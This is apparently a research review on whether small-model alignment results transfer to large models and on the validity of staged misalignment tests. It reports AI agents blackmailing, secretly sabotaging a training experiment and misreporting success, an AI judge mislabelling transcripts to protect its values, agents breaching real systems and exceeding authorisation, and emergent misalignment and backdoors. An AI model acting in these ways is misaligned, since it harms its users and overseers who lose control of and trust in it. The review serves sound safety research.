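The idea of training on reasons came from Anthropic's work on its own models, described in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). De la Fuente and Conmy tested it in small models, though the transfer that matters most for safety is from small models to large ones. The idea held for boxing and for a second habit, showing concern for animals. It also seemed to hold for arguing against shutdown, although the comparison answers there still contained practical arguments for keeping the assistant running. This partly validates the small models, since they reproduced a pattern that researchers had already seen in a large one. De la Fuente and Conmy didn't repeat the boxing experiment at 32 billion parameters.

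The effect of who writes the training answers did hold in larger models. Earlier work on model organisms had found that training a model on another model's writing can damage its abilities. Models with 4 billion parameters scored 67% to 69% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, after training on answers they had rewritten themselves, and 57% to 60% after training on answers rewritten by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. The untrained model scored about 73%.

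The same thing happened at 32 billion parameters, in a model that learned to misbehave less from answers written by Claude Opus. Its GPQA score fell from about 70% to 48%. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed in nearly 3,000 of the model's own answers to unrelated questions, the score averaged 69% over three seeds, and the model misbehaved in 4% of staged scenarios, compared with 40% to 46% before any of this training. The order of training mattered. In an earlier run that added the model's own answers only after training on Claude's, the score recovered but the misbehaviour returned.

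They also predicted, in a preregistered test, that training on extra answers written by Sonnet would not repair the damage. The model trained this way scored 39%, compared with 72% when trained on its own answers. Because the prediction could have failed, this result is better evidence for the lesson than another demonstration that the remedy works, though it rests on a single training run.

The lesson may apply less broadly than it seems to. At 4 billion parameters, the difference between the two kinds of training data showed up on GPQA but not clearly on a broad test of knowledge or on a maths test. The larger model, at 32 billion parameters, was only eight times the size and came from the same family (Alibaba's Qwen). De la Fuente and Conmy also acknowledge that perhaps none of their transfer results was very surprising. If everyone expected a result to carry over, the fact that it did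 is weak evidence that an unexpected one would.

### The case that small models are good stand-ins

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that safety results from small models can transfer to large ones. They want governments to require any company releasing a frontier model to also release a small "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data and teach it to imitate the large model, at an estimated cost of less than $100,000. Outside researchers could then use the analog to develop safety methods. The proposal depends on those methods also working in the large model.

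Much of their evidence comes from steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A researcher averages these over two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction v, which she then adds at a chosen strength α while the model is writing:

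new activation = old activation + α × v/|v|

Large and small models have activations of different lengths, so a direction can't simply be copied from one to the other. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, ran the same text through Google's Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and fitted a matrix A and an offset p that predict the large model's activations from the small one's:

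large model's activation ≈ A × small model's activation + p

They then found the direction for refusal in the small model, converted it in this way, and used it to make the large model stop refusing harmful requests. The converted direction worked about as well as one found in the large model itself. Each point in that comparison averages only 15 responses, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Converted directions also gave results close to those from the large model's own directions on most of a separate set of multiple-choice tasks.

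Upadhyay and colleagues describe two similar results. Oozeer, one of their co-authors, and others planted a hidden trigger in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. A direction that disabled it there also worked in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion, cutting the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. Lee and colleagues transferred directions from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. In these experiments, the larger model was about three to eight times the size of the smaller one. An analog of the proposed size would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the model it stands for, so none of them covers the range the policy needs. Bello and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model with 100 million parameters could be used to steer one with 70 billion. They also report that Oozeer's group had mixed or negative results with the kind of linear conversion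 that worked for Bello's group.

Another difficulty for the policy is that outsiders with only the analog could find a direction but couldn't convert it, because fitting A and p takes activations from both models. The company would have to do the conversion. Successful steering shows that the two models represent refusal in similar ways, but not that the same training would give them the same faults, which is what someone who studies alignment in a small network usually wants to know.

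An Anthropic project from August 2026 addresses that question more directly, because it applied training methods found on small models to larger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, training each model for up to about 30 minutes on one processor. The researchers then applied a leading method for each fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and it still reduced the fault in all ten cases.

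The best score from 150 attempts is partly luck, so it helps that Chen and colleagues tested each winning method again on larger models. This test wasn't completely independent, because they had chosen the methods by their scores on the same benchmark with smaller models. They also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another. They hadn't used Petri to choose the methods, and the larger models' Petri results also improved for almost every fault.

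This is good evidence that a method that helps in a small model tends to help in one a few times larger. But applying the largest increase to the largest starting model would give only about 33 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also worked with models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but the agents searched for new methods there, so those results don't count as transfer. The project also didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

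Side effects could also change with model size. The check on general ability would usually detect only drops of more than 11 to 13 percentage points. On a test of following instructions, all ten winning methods lowered the small models' scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

### Emergent misalignment at different sizes

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, present the main evidence against relying on small models. They studied emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on code with security holes and another on secure code. Both copies completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence was about what the speaker would do if someone they trusted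 betrayed them. In the completion from a copy trained on secure code, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the one from the copy trained on insecure code, the speaker threatened the person with a gun.

This table shows how much worse the insecure copy scored in each of two training runs:

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
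| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no effect | no effect |

GPT-4o, which has an estimated 200 billion parameters, also became misaligned. Across all 13 models, size correlated with the severity of misalignment (0.67). A company that had trained only an 8-billion-parameter model on insecure code would probably have seen no misalignment, and could have concluded that such data were harmless.

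Schreiber and Goldstein suggest there may be a threshold at about 200 billion parameters, because only models of that size or larger showed the effect in both runs. The table doesn't support such a definite boundary. Llama's average change was 1.53 points, more than Qwen3-235B's 1.12, and Llama was left out of that group only because its first run wasn't statistically significant. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The result also depends heavily on the two DeepSeek models, which are almost three times the size of the next largest.

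The small models' apparent safety also depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which insecure code had no such effect on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but medical data made it misbehave about 42% of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters by training it on bad medical, financial and sports advice. So small models can become misaligned in this way, but insecure code doesn't reliably cause it.

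Training time could explain part of the pattern. The misbehaviour appeared late, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 still looked aligned at step 8 of 40, and Qwen3-30B-Base looked aligned until step 32. If large models just become misaligned sooner, some of the seven unaffected models might have become misaligned with longer training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model for one pass through the data, so their experiment can't show whether those models were resistant or only needed more training.

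### Trends that change direction

A forecast based on several small models can also be wrong. An earlier study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, which Schreiber and Goldstein cite, found that larger models tended to become less misaligned (correlation −0.63), though the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). Anyone who had extended that trend to 671 billion parameters would have expected the largest models to be the safest, but they were the worst affected.

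A clearer reversal comes from research on capabilities. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, in evaluations that stopped at 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested 11 of these tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters. Performance kept getting worse on only four of the tasks, while on six it fell at first and then rose again in the largest models. These tasks weren't about alignment, but the downward trend on each had looked consistent over a wide range of sizes.

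Findings about a model's design may also fail to carry over to larger models. One group reported that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, keep their safety training better when retrained. Schreiber and Goldstein think this holds only at small sizes, because the two models that became misaligned in both runs have this design. However, they had no open model of the ordinary design above 70 billion parameters to compare these two with, which weakens their evidence.

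### Predicting the largest model before measuring it

These cases suggest that a researcher could test transfer fairly by measuring the same behaviour in models of several sizes, fitting a trend, and recording a prediction for a much larger model before testing it. She would then repeat these steps with other families of models.

The prediction needs a margin of error, which grows quickly beyond the measured sizes. Suppose she has models with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion parameters, and failure rates follow a straight line when she plots them against the number of doublings in size. If individual results scatter around the line with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of a prediction at x₀ doublings is

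s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where n is the number of models, xᵢ is each model's position and x̄ is the average position. With s at 2 percentage points, the 95% interval is plus or minus 7 points for another model with 8 billion parameters, 11 points for one with 128 billion, and 15 points for one with 640 billion. A forecast of 20% at 128 billion parameters would therefore count as correct if the true rate were anywhere from 9% to 31%. She could narrow the interval by averaging several training seeds at each size, or by including more sizes over a wider range.

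Even this interval assumes that the line stays straight beyond the small models, and only testing the large model can show whether it does. The forecast should be more accurate than assuming that the large model will behave like the 32-billion-parameter one. Repeating the test in other model families matters because each family supplies only one success or failure. If forecasts succeed in five families out of five, the 95% lower confidence limit on the method's success rate is only 55%.

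She also has to measure every model the same way. De la Fuente and Conmy once saw a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two versions of a model tested on different occasions, but it fell to 0.2 points when they tested both in one session. An error of that size could easily create or hide a trend. She should therefore record her forecast first and then test all the models together.

Choosing models by rules fixed in advance prevents a researcher from picking those that fit a preferred conclusion. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this for half of its eight models, taking the newest suitable release between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters from each of four families. It adds the other four to give a range of sizes, but that range mixes model generations. Its Gemma models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters date from March 2025, while the one with 31 billion belongs to the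 next generation, from April 2026. A difference between the largest Gemma model and the two smaller ones could therefore come from size or from a year of changes in how Google trains its models.

None of the studies above passes the whole test. Schreiber and Goldstein cover the sizes and families it requires, but they calculated their trend after seeing every result. Chen and colleagues fixed each method before trying it on a larger model, but they tested only one increase in size per fault and predicted only that the method would still help. This kind of evidence can help a company choose which of two methods to develop further, but it can't be used to estimate how often a much larger model will fail.

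### Repeated self-improvement in one small model

Many people worry that AI systems which improve themselves will drift a little further from their original goals at each step. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model answered 189 questions about programming, maths and facts, and revised each answer for up to 20 cycles. A program scored every revision and wrote the instructions for the next one. Answers improved by 18.3% on programming and 16.8% on maths, but only 3.8% on factual questions.

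Sahoo and colleagues measured drift with an index that compares each new answer with the first one. The index weights differences in meaning at 38%, in the statistical distribution of answers at 29%, in format at 21% and in vocabulary at 12%. The average stayed at about 0.34, below an alarm level of 0.44, and they conclude that their safeguards preserve alignment during self-improvement.

The experiment can't support that conclusion even for the 8-billion-parameter model. Correcting a mistake changes the first answer, so it raises the index without making the model less aligned. A run was supposed to stop once the index passed the alarm level, which by itself helps keep the average low. Sahoo and colleagues did no run without the safeguards, and say only that unprotected self-improvement "would likely exhibit substantially higher drift". Their report also gives conflicting figures for the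 share of tasks that settled on a stable answer (27.5% and 91.5%) and for the number used to set the alarm level (6 and 18).

The study tested one model size from one family and made no forecast for a larger model, so the abstract's phrase "systematically validated at scale" is misleading about whether the results transfer. The study also leaves out the process that people worry about, in which a system trains its own successor and could pass on a changed disposition to every later version. The model in this experiment revises its answers by following new instructions, and its parameters don't change.

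### Real models at successive stages of training

*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, June 2026) studied real training in two open models, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters and Tulu 3 with 8 billion. The developers had published a copy of each model at four stages, from the end of its initial training to the finished product, so the researchers could observe the full post-training process, which small-network studies usually leave out.

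The experiment used 15 tasks that asked a model for a random number, such as a digit or a die roll. For each task, it began the model's reply with one of 100 phrases and collected 2,000 valid answers per phrase. Before post-training, the phrase made a large difference. A model might favour 7 after one phrase and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave nearly the same mixture of numbers whatever the phrase, and that mixture closely matched one the model had already produced before post-training. Later training mostly concentrated the answers further on the numbers that were already popular.

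Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid crystallising around a seed. They also found that a mixture from one family's untrained model could match the result of fine-tuning in the other family, which they take as evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one company's recipe.

But they searched for the matching mixture after seeing the fine-tuned model's answers. With 100 candidates, the closest one will often be fairly close even if fine-tuning didn't start from it. The comparison between families has the same weakness, because the search used the second family's fine-tuned answers. To make a forecast, they would have to pick the mixture from the untrained model alone, which they list as a question for future work.

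The study therefore meets one part of the test by including a second model family, and it uses realistic training. It doesn't cover a range of sizes, since 7 billion and 8 billion parameters are practically the same. Samanta and colleagues say that other scales still need checking, and they leave open whether the pattern extends to open-ended writing, conversation or reasoning. A preference for the number 7 is also very different from a preference for honesty.

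The missing part would take fairly little compute to run. The same developer has published the intermediate stages of larger models in both families, up to 32 billion parameters for OLMo 2 and 405 billion for Tulu 3. A researcher could use the smaller models to work out how to pick the mixture in advance, record her choice for the largest ones, and then check it without training anything.

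## Large models tested in invented situations

Researchers who test a large model in a staged scenario don't have to extrapolate from a small network. But any conclusion about real use depends on whether the model would act the same way in a real setting, and on how often similar situations come up.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment, published in June 2025. Agentic misalignment is when an AI agent acts against the people it works for to pursue its own aims. Anthropic had 16 models from several companies work as email agents at fictional firms. In the main scenario, the model read emails showing that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

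*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail about 96% of the time in a text-only version of this test. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a second scenario, models with a goal such as protecting American interests could send secret plans to a competitor, and every model did so at least sometimes. In a third, most models let a manager die by cancelling an emergency alert when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals.

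Anthropic also varied the conditions. The technology news site The Decoder reports that explicit rules, such as one against using personal affairs as leverage, reduced the harmful behaviour without eliminating it. Models behaved mostly safely only when they faced neither a threat nor a conflicting goal. Comparing these conditions is more informative than the 96% figure because it shows that the threat and the conflict help cause the behaviour.

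Anthropic cautioned that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives, such as raising the problem with someone. It called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". But it argued that consistent results across companies point to a fundamental risk from AI agents rather than a flaw in one company's training. The results do show that models from more than one company can behave this way. They are weaker evidence of a general tendency, because all the models faced the same few scenarios, and a story that strongly suggests blackmail could elicit it from many models.

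The scenarios have since lost much of their value as a test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Training on examples that only showed good behaviour reduced misconduct on three such tests from 22% to 15%, and examples that also explained the assistant's values reduced it to about 3%. But training so close to the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. A low score could therefore mean that a developer had corrected the model's behaviour only in well-known scenarios.

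*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on newer models and found no harmful actions in 48 attempts. Each of the 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method had only three attempts, and finding no harmful actions in three attempts is compatible with a harmful-action rate as high as 63%. Some of the blackmail attempts also ended before the model had stated an action. The study's preregistration classed a result of zero as a failure to measure anything, and the paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

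### The summer 2026 follow-up

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote new scenarios for newer models. They used Petri, the automated audit that Chen and colleagues had also run. For three scenarios they ran 12 or 13 models 20 times each, and GPT-5.5 classified the transcripts:

| Scenario | What counted | Highest rate | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
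| A research agent objects to a training experiment | Secret sabotage | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | One model 1 of 20, ten models 0 |
| A founder hides a payment to himself while closing his company | Altering company records to hide evidence | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | From 19 of 20 down to 0 |
| An AI company publishes a misleading safety result | Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models 1 of 20, six models 0 |

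In one run of the first scenario, Gemini worked on a fictional project to remove a model's representations of its own inner states. It objected, and the project lead overruled it. It then replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros, so the training ran normally but removed nothing. It reported success and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Many other models also interfered, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs, but they told the team what they had done.

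Twenty runs give wide confidence intervals. The 95% interval for Gemini's rate of secret sabotage is about 34% to 74%, and a result of zero in 20 runs is still consistent with a true rate of 16%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but not to rank the models.

Their fourth experiment is better controlled. An AI judge read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label each one "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, the judge learned that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. In another, transcripts labelled "compliant" would be penalized instead. As the judge, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls with the first version and 3.3% with the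 second.

Only the stated consequence differed between the versions, so it must have caused the change. The 90 calls per version covered only 18 transcripts, but the difference would exceed six standard errors even with 18 independent observations per version. This is strong evidence of a mechanism, but weaker evidence about which companies' models make reliable judges, because the transcripts all involved values that Claude models tend to defend. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% of calls with the first version, but Lynch and colleagues had not searched equally hard for transcripts that would lead it to mislabel.

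### Scenarios that researchers kept because they worked

Lynch and colleagues say they were looking for failures. They wrote scenarios, ran them, read the transcripts and revised the scenarios, often while testing particular models. They then measured how often the failures occurred in the versions they kept.

Suppose a researcher drafts 100 scenarios. The model never misbehaves in 95 of them and misbehaves 80% of the time in the other five, so the average rate is 4%. If she publishes only one of the five, readers will see 80%. Repeating that scenario with new random seeds can correct for a lucky transcript, but the rate will still be 80% because new runs don't correct for her choice of scenario.

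The scenario about the misleading safety result shows how much revising a scenario can affect its results. In the case study that Lynch and colleagues describe at length, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a worried employee evidence and helped her word a post questioning the result in a channel shared with other companies. In the 20 counted runs, the same model never sent confidential information out itself. The count excludes anything a person sends, so it doesn't cover the kind of help given in the case study. But Lynch and colleagues also say that earlier drafts, with a more active human character, produced more disclosures by the model, so its rate of zero partly reflects the revision.

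How researchers select scenarios can bias comparisons between models in either direction. One model may score badly because researchers spent weeks adapting the scenario to it, while another scores well because nobody looked for its weak points. Searching for failures is still a sensible way to find out whether they exist. One convincing transcript was enough to show that a current model can sabotage an experiment and report success, and a random sample of ordinary situations might have needed thousands of runs to produce such a transcript.

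### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some evidence supports the common assumption that it makes models look safer than they are. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager much more often when it judged the situation to be real. This is only a correlation, but Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment that comes closer to showing a cause. When researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

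A model might also behave worse in a test because it treats the stakes as unreal or plays along with a story. Kutasov and colleagues believe Claude treated the 2025 scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in fiction. In a related sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, part of the measured rate of misbehavior reflects science fiction rather than how the model treats actual users.

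Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that secretly sabotaged the experiment in more than one run. It also suspected a test most often, in 12 of 20 runs. Within its own runs, however, suspicion made little difference. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested how making scenarios more realistic affects measured misbehaviour. At each step, the simulator drafted several possible actions, a copy of the tested model criticised them, and the simulator used the version that seemed most like real use. Across 149 scenarios, measured misbehaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic, unrequested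 steps, such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic versions no longer prompted. The Claude models refused blatantly harmful requests but were more likely to go along with harm disguised as routine work.

So the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the kind of misbehaviour. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of awareness, because the more realistic versions also contained less pressure and subtler requests. Those versions were still not fully realistic. When Opus 4.8 compared them with real transcripts, it picked the simulated one as more realistic only 7% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would score about 50%.

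Asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test can itself suggest a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added a sentence asking models to say whether they were in an evaluation or a real deployment, and the transcripts showed models treating that sentence as a sign of an evaluation. Researchers can instead read a model's reasoning without asking, but that reasoning can be inconsistent. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models often mention the possibility of a test and later reason confidently as if the situation were real. It also found that a threat of replacement generally made an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious. That threat is central to the blackmail scenario, so the element meant to provoke blackmail may also make the model suspect a test.

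### What a model says and what an agent does

Many tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, without simulating the surroundings. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such tests lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are meant to measure. In one of its examples, the model is asked to imagine being a babysitter and to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Choosing correctly shows that the model recognises the right answer, but not that it would act that way in a real situation.

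An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between an agent and a model that answers a questionnaire:

- A question states the morally important facts, while an agent may have to find them among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
- A question usually offers a few fixed answers, while an agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
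- A question is usually over after one reply, while an agent sees the results of its actions and adapts.
- A scaffold may add memory and planning, which change how the model reaches a decision.

Their evidence includes studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. They concede that the case is still preliminary, and a result from Kutasov and colleagues complicates it. Training Claude on conversations in which it only advised users about their own ethical dilemmas sharply reduced its misconduct in scenarios where it acted as an agent. Chat training can therefore change what agents do, but this doesn't show that a model's answers predict its actions well. A researcher could test that by giving many models the same situations both as questions and as working environments, then checking whether the models that answer badly also act badly.

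Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider the agentic misalignment scenarios much better than questionnaires, but say that the scenarios' construct validity, too, has yet to be demonstrated. They suggest first checking whether a scenario detects the fault in model organisms that have it.

### Real deployments are strange too

Defenders of staged scenarios point out that real deployments are often bizarre too, which is a good reply to the complaint that the scenarios are unrealistic. Some programmers leave coding agents running unattended overnight in a loop that repeats the same instruction until every test passes. Companies write system prompts full of capital letters and warnings. Tools break, and models get stuck repeating themselves. A model without access to the news may even label real recent events as fabricated, so some models express doubt about situations that are real.

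Millions of people set up agents however they like, and some will create conflicts and pressures that no careful designer would choose. A failure therefore can't be ignored just because it happened in an odd situation. This supports the conclusion that such failures are possible in real use.

It doesn't supply a rate, because the overall failure rate is a sum over all the situations in which people use the model:

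overall rate = sum of (share of use in each situation × failure rate in that situation)

A staged scenario estimates how often a model fails in one kind of situation. The number of failures in deployment also depends on how often that situation arises. If a situation like the blackmail scenario arose in one session in a million, a 96% blackmail rate would add about one case per million sessions. If it arose in one in 10,000, it would add about 96 per million. The 2025 study's results are consistent with either frequency. To estimate the total, someone would have to count how often each kind of strange situation occurs in deployment. Each kind needs its own count because, for example, an overnight coding loop puts an agent under pressure to finish but doesn't give it a manager's secrets.

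### Agents that acted on real systems

In 2026, AI companies reported that their own agents had taken unauthorised actions on real systems. Some reports came from monitoring everyday work inside the companies. OpenAI found cases where GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what a user had authorised so that a task would keep running, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had, in rare cases, tried to get around restrictions to finish what a user had asked for (both described in Lim and Neo, 2026, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*).

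Other incidents reached outside organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that two Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency.

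These events support the broadest finding of the staged scenarios, that capable agents sometimes take harmful steps nobody asked for when those steps help them towards a goal. They also suggest that such behaviour is not limited to fictional settings. In the Hugging Face case, the agents tried to learn how a scorer worked, so they were presumably aware of being evaluated, but this awareness did not make them behave well.

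Lynch and colleagues describe an incident that resembles the blackmail scenario more closely and didn't involve a laboratory's own agent. A volunteer who maintained a piece of open-source software rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. This supports the finding that an agent may try to coerce a person who obstructs it, though this agent faced a rejected contribution rather than a threat of shutdown.

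The more dramatic findings remain untested. The motive METR described concerned a scorer, not survival, so we can learn little from it about whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. None of these events shows a model letting a person die, or secretly ruining an experiment because it objects to it. The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that they don't happen, because successful secret sabotage is less likely to attract attention than a break-in at another company.

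The incidents don't confirm any of the measured rates either. Nobody had used the scenarios to record a forecast of how often such incidents would occur, and the public doesn't know how many agent sessions took place without an incident. The 700 agents at Hugging Face can't count as 700 separate failures, because they communicated with each other and shared a set-up.

### Starting from a defined set of real sessions

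Lim and Neo's own study is a good example of a stronger design. They wanted to measure overeagerness, where an agent goes beyond what the user would reasonably expect while trying to help. They started with 5,851 public records of people working with coding agents, narrowed them to 716 by fixed criteria, and drew 100, taking at most four from any one project. They cut each session at a natural pause and had an AI model continue it, playing both the user and the computer while steering towards a temptation. Three models each faced three temptations in all 100 sessions, which makes 900 tests:

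| Temptation | Sessions in which the model gave in, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A colleague's login details are within reach when the user's own fail | 1 to 6, depending on the model |
| The user only asks questions, but the agent could start changing files | 6 to 31 |
| A file that the task requires changing is locked | 87 to 94 |

Lim and Neo report all three scenarios, including the one with a rate near zero, so readers can see that the rate depended far more on the scenario than on the model. If they had published only the locked-file scenario, all three models would have looked reckless.

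A locked file is ambiguous because an agent might mistake the lock for a fault it should repair. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the same 100 sessions with an explicit rule against changing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped changing them, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. Most of the original behaviour was apparently a misunderstanding that a clear instruction could fix, but Kimi K3's remaining cases were not. Lim and Neo needed this matched control to distinguish the two.

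To check realism, they showed an AI judge pairs of transcripts and asked which was more realistic, without revealing which one contained simulated material. The judge preferred the continued sessions to other real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the untouched originals and 29% for scenarios that a simulator had invented from scratch. The comparison used only ten of the 100 original sessions, and the judge was a language model. Human raters who don't know which transcripts are real would be a useful addition.

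Lim and Neo had a person check 30 of the behaviour verdicts without seeing the AI judge's answers. For the sessions with only questions, the person disagreed with three of ten verdicts because the agent had edited only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo kept their strict definition, under which any edit counts. Under the person's definition, only about 55% of the flagged cases would count, so Kimi's 31 sessions might fall to about 17. Ten transcripts are too few to make that figure precise, but the difference shows how much a rate can depend on how the scorer defines the behaviour.

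The study estimates how often a model misbehaves once someone has steered a real coding session towards a given temptation. This still isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, because an AI model chose the most suitable place to interrupt each session and the researchers invented the temptations. To get closer to that rate, a researcher could count how often locked files and failed logins occur in the original 5,851 sessions and weight the results by those frequencies.

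The same openness would help with searches like Lynch and colleagues'. In addition to the scenarios in their table of results, they wrote some about divorce, boardroom coercion, workplace surveillance and the theft of an AI model, but they describe transcripts from only the divorce and boardroom scenarios. If they listed every scenario and draft they tried, with the number of runs and failures for each, readers could see how many attempts it took to get a striking result.

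## Simulated users and societies made of language models

In many large tests of AI assistants, another language model plays the user, as in Lim and Neo's continued coding sessions. Researchers also have language models play voters, companies and governments that react to each other over many rounds. A safety conclusion from such a study can depend on how these simulated people and institutions behave, even if the AI system being tested is real.

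### How a language model plays a person

The simplest way to simulate a user is to give a language model a written instruction. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the instruction describes a customer who wants, say, a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and the model writes the customer's side of the conversation.

A simulated society needs more components than a simulated user. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, describe the usual ones. Each agent has a persona, which researchers write by hand, generate with AI or take from real data. It often also has a memory that stores events for later use and a module that makes plans. It can talk to other agents or change its surroundings, for example by marking a toilet as occupied. The approach became popular in 2023, after researchers populated a simulated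 small town, modelled on the game The Sims, with 'generative agents' of this kind.

The fluent conversations in these towns are a large part of their appeal, but they show only that a model has learned how people write. A model can write a convincing message from an angry customer, yet fail to produce one at the moments when a real customer would get angry. Readers also can't tell how realistic the conversations are just by reading them. Larooij and Törnberg note that untrained people are poor at recognising AI text, while studies that measure the text find that models write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do.

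Studies of simulated social media usually aim to find out how a feed algorithm affects its users, but many of them check whether the simulated posts resemble real ones. Even a close match in wording may be irrelevant to that question. Unless the algorithm sorts posts by their wording, the results depend on when and how the simulated users react to each other, so researchers would have to compare those reactions with those of real users.

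### Simulated customers compared with real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison for τ-bench. The researchers recruited 451 people online to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the customer-service agent for both. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how closely people resemble each other.

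Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four describe behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer handles uncertainty, and how the customer reacts to problems. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers, and the sixth compares how they rate the service. Each behaviour score averages several comparisons of this form:

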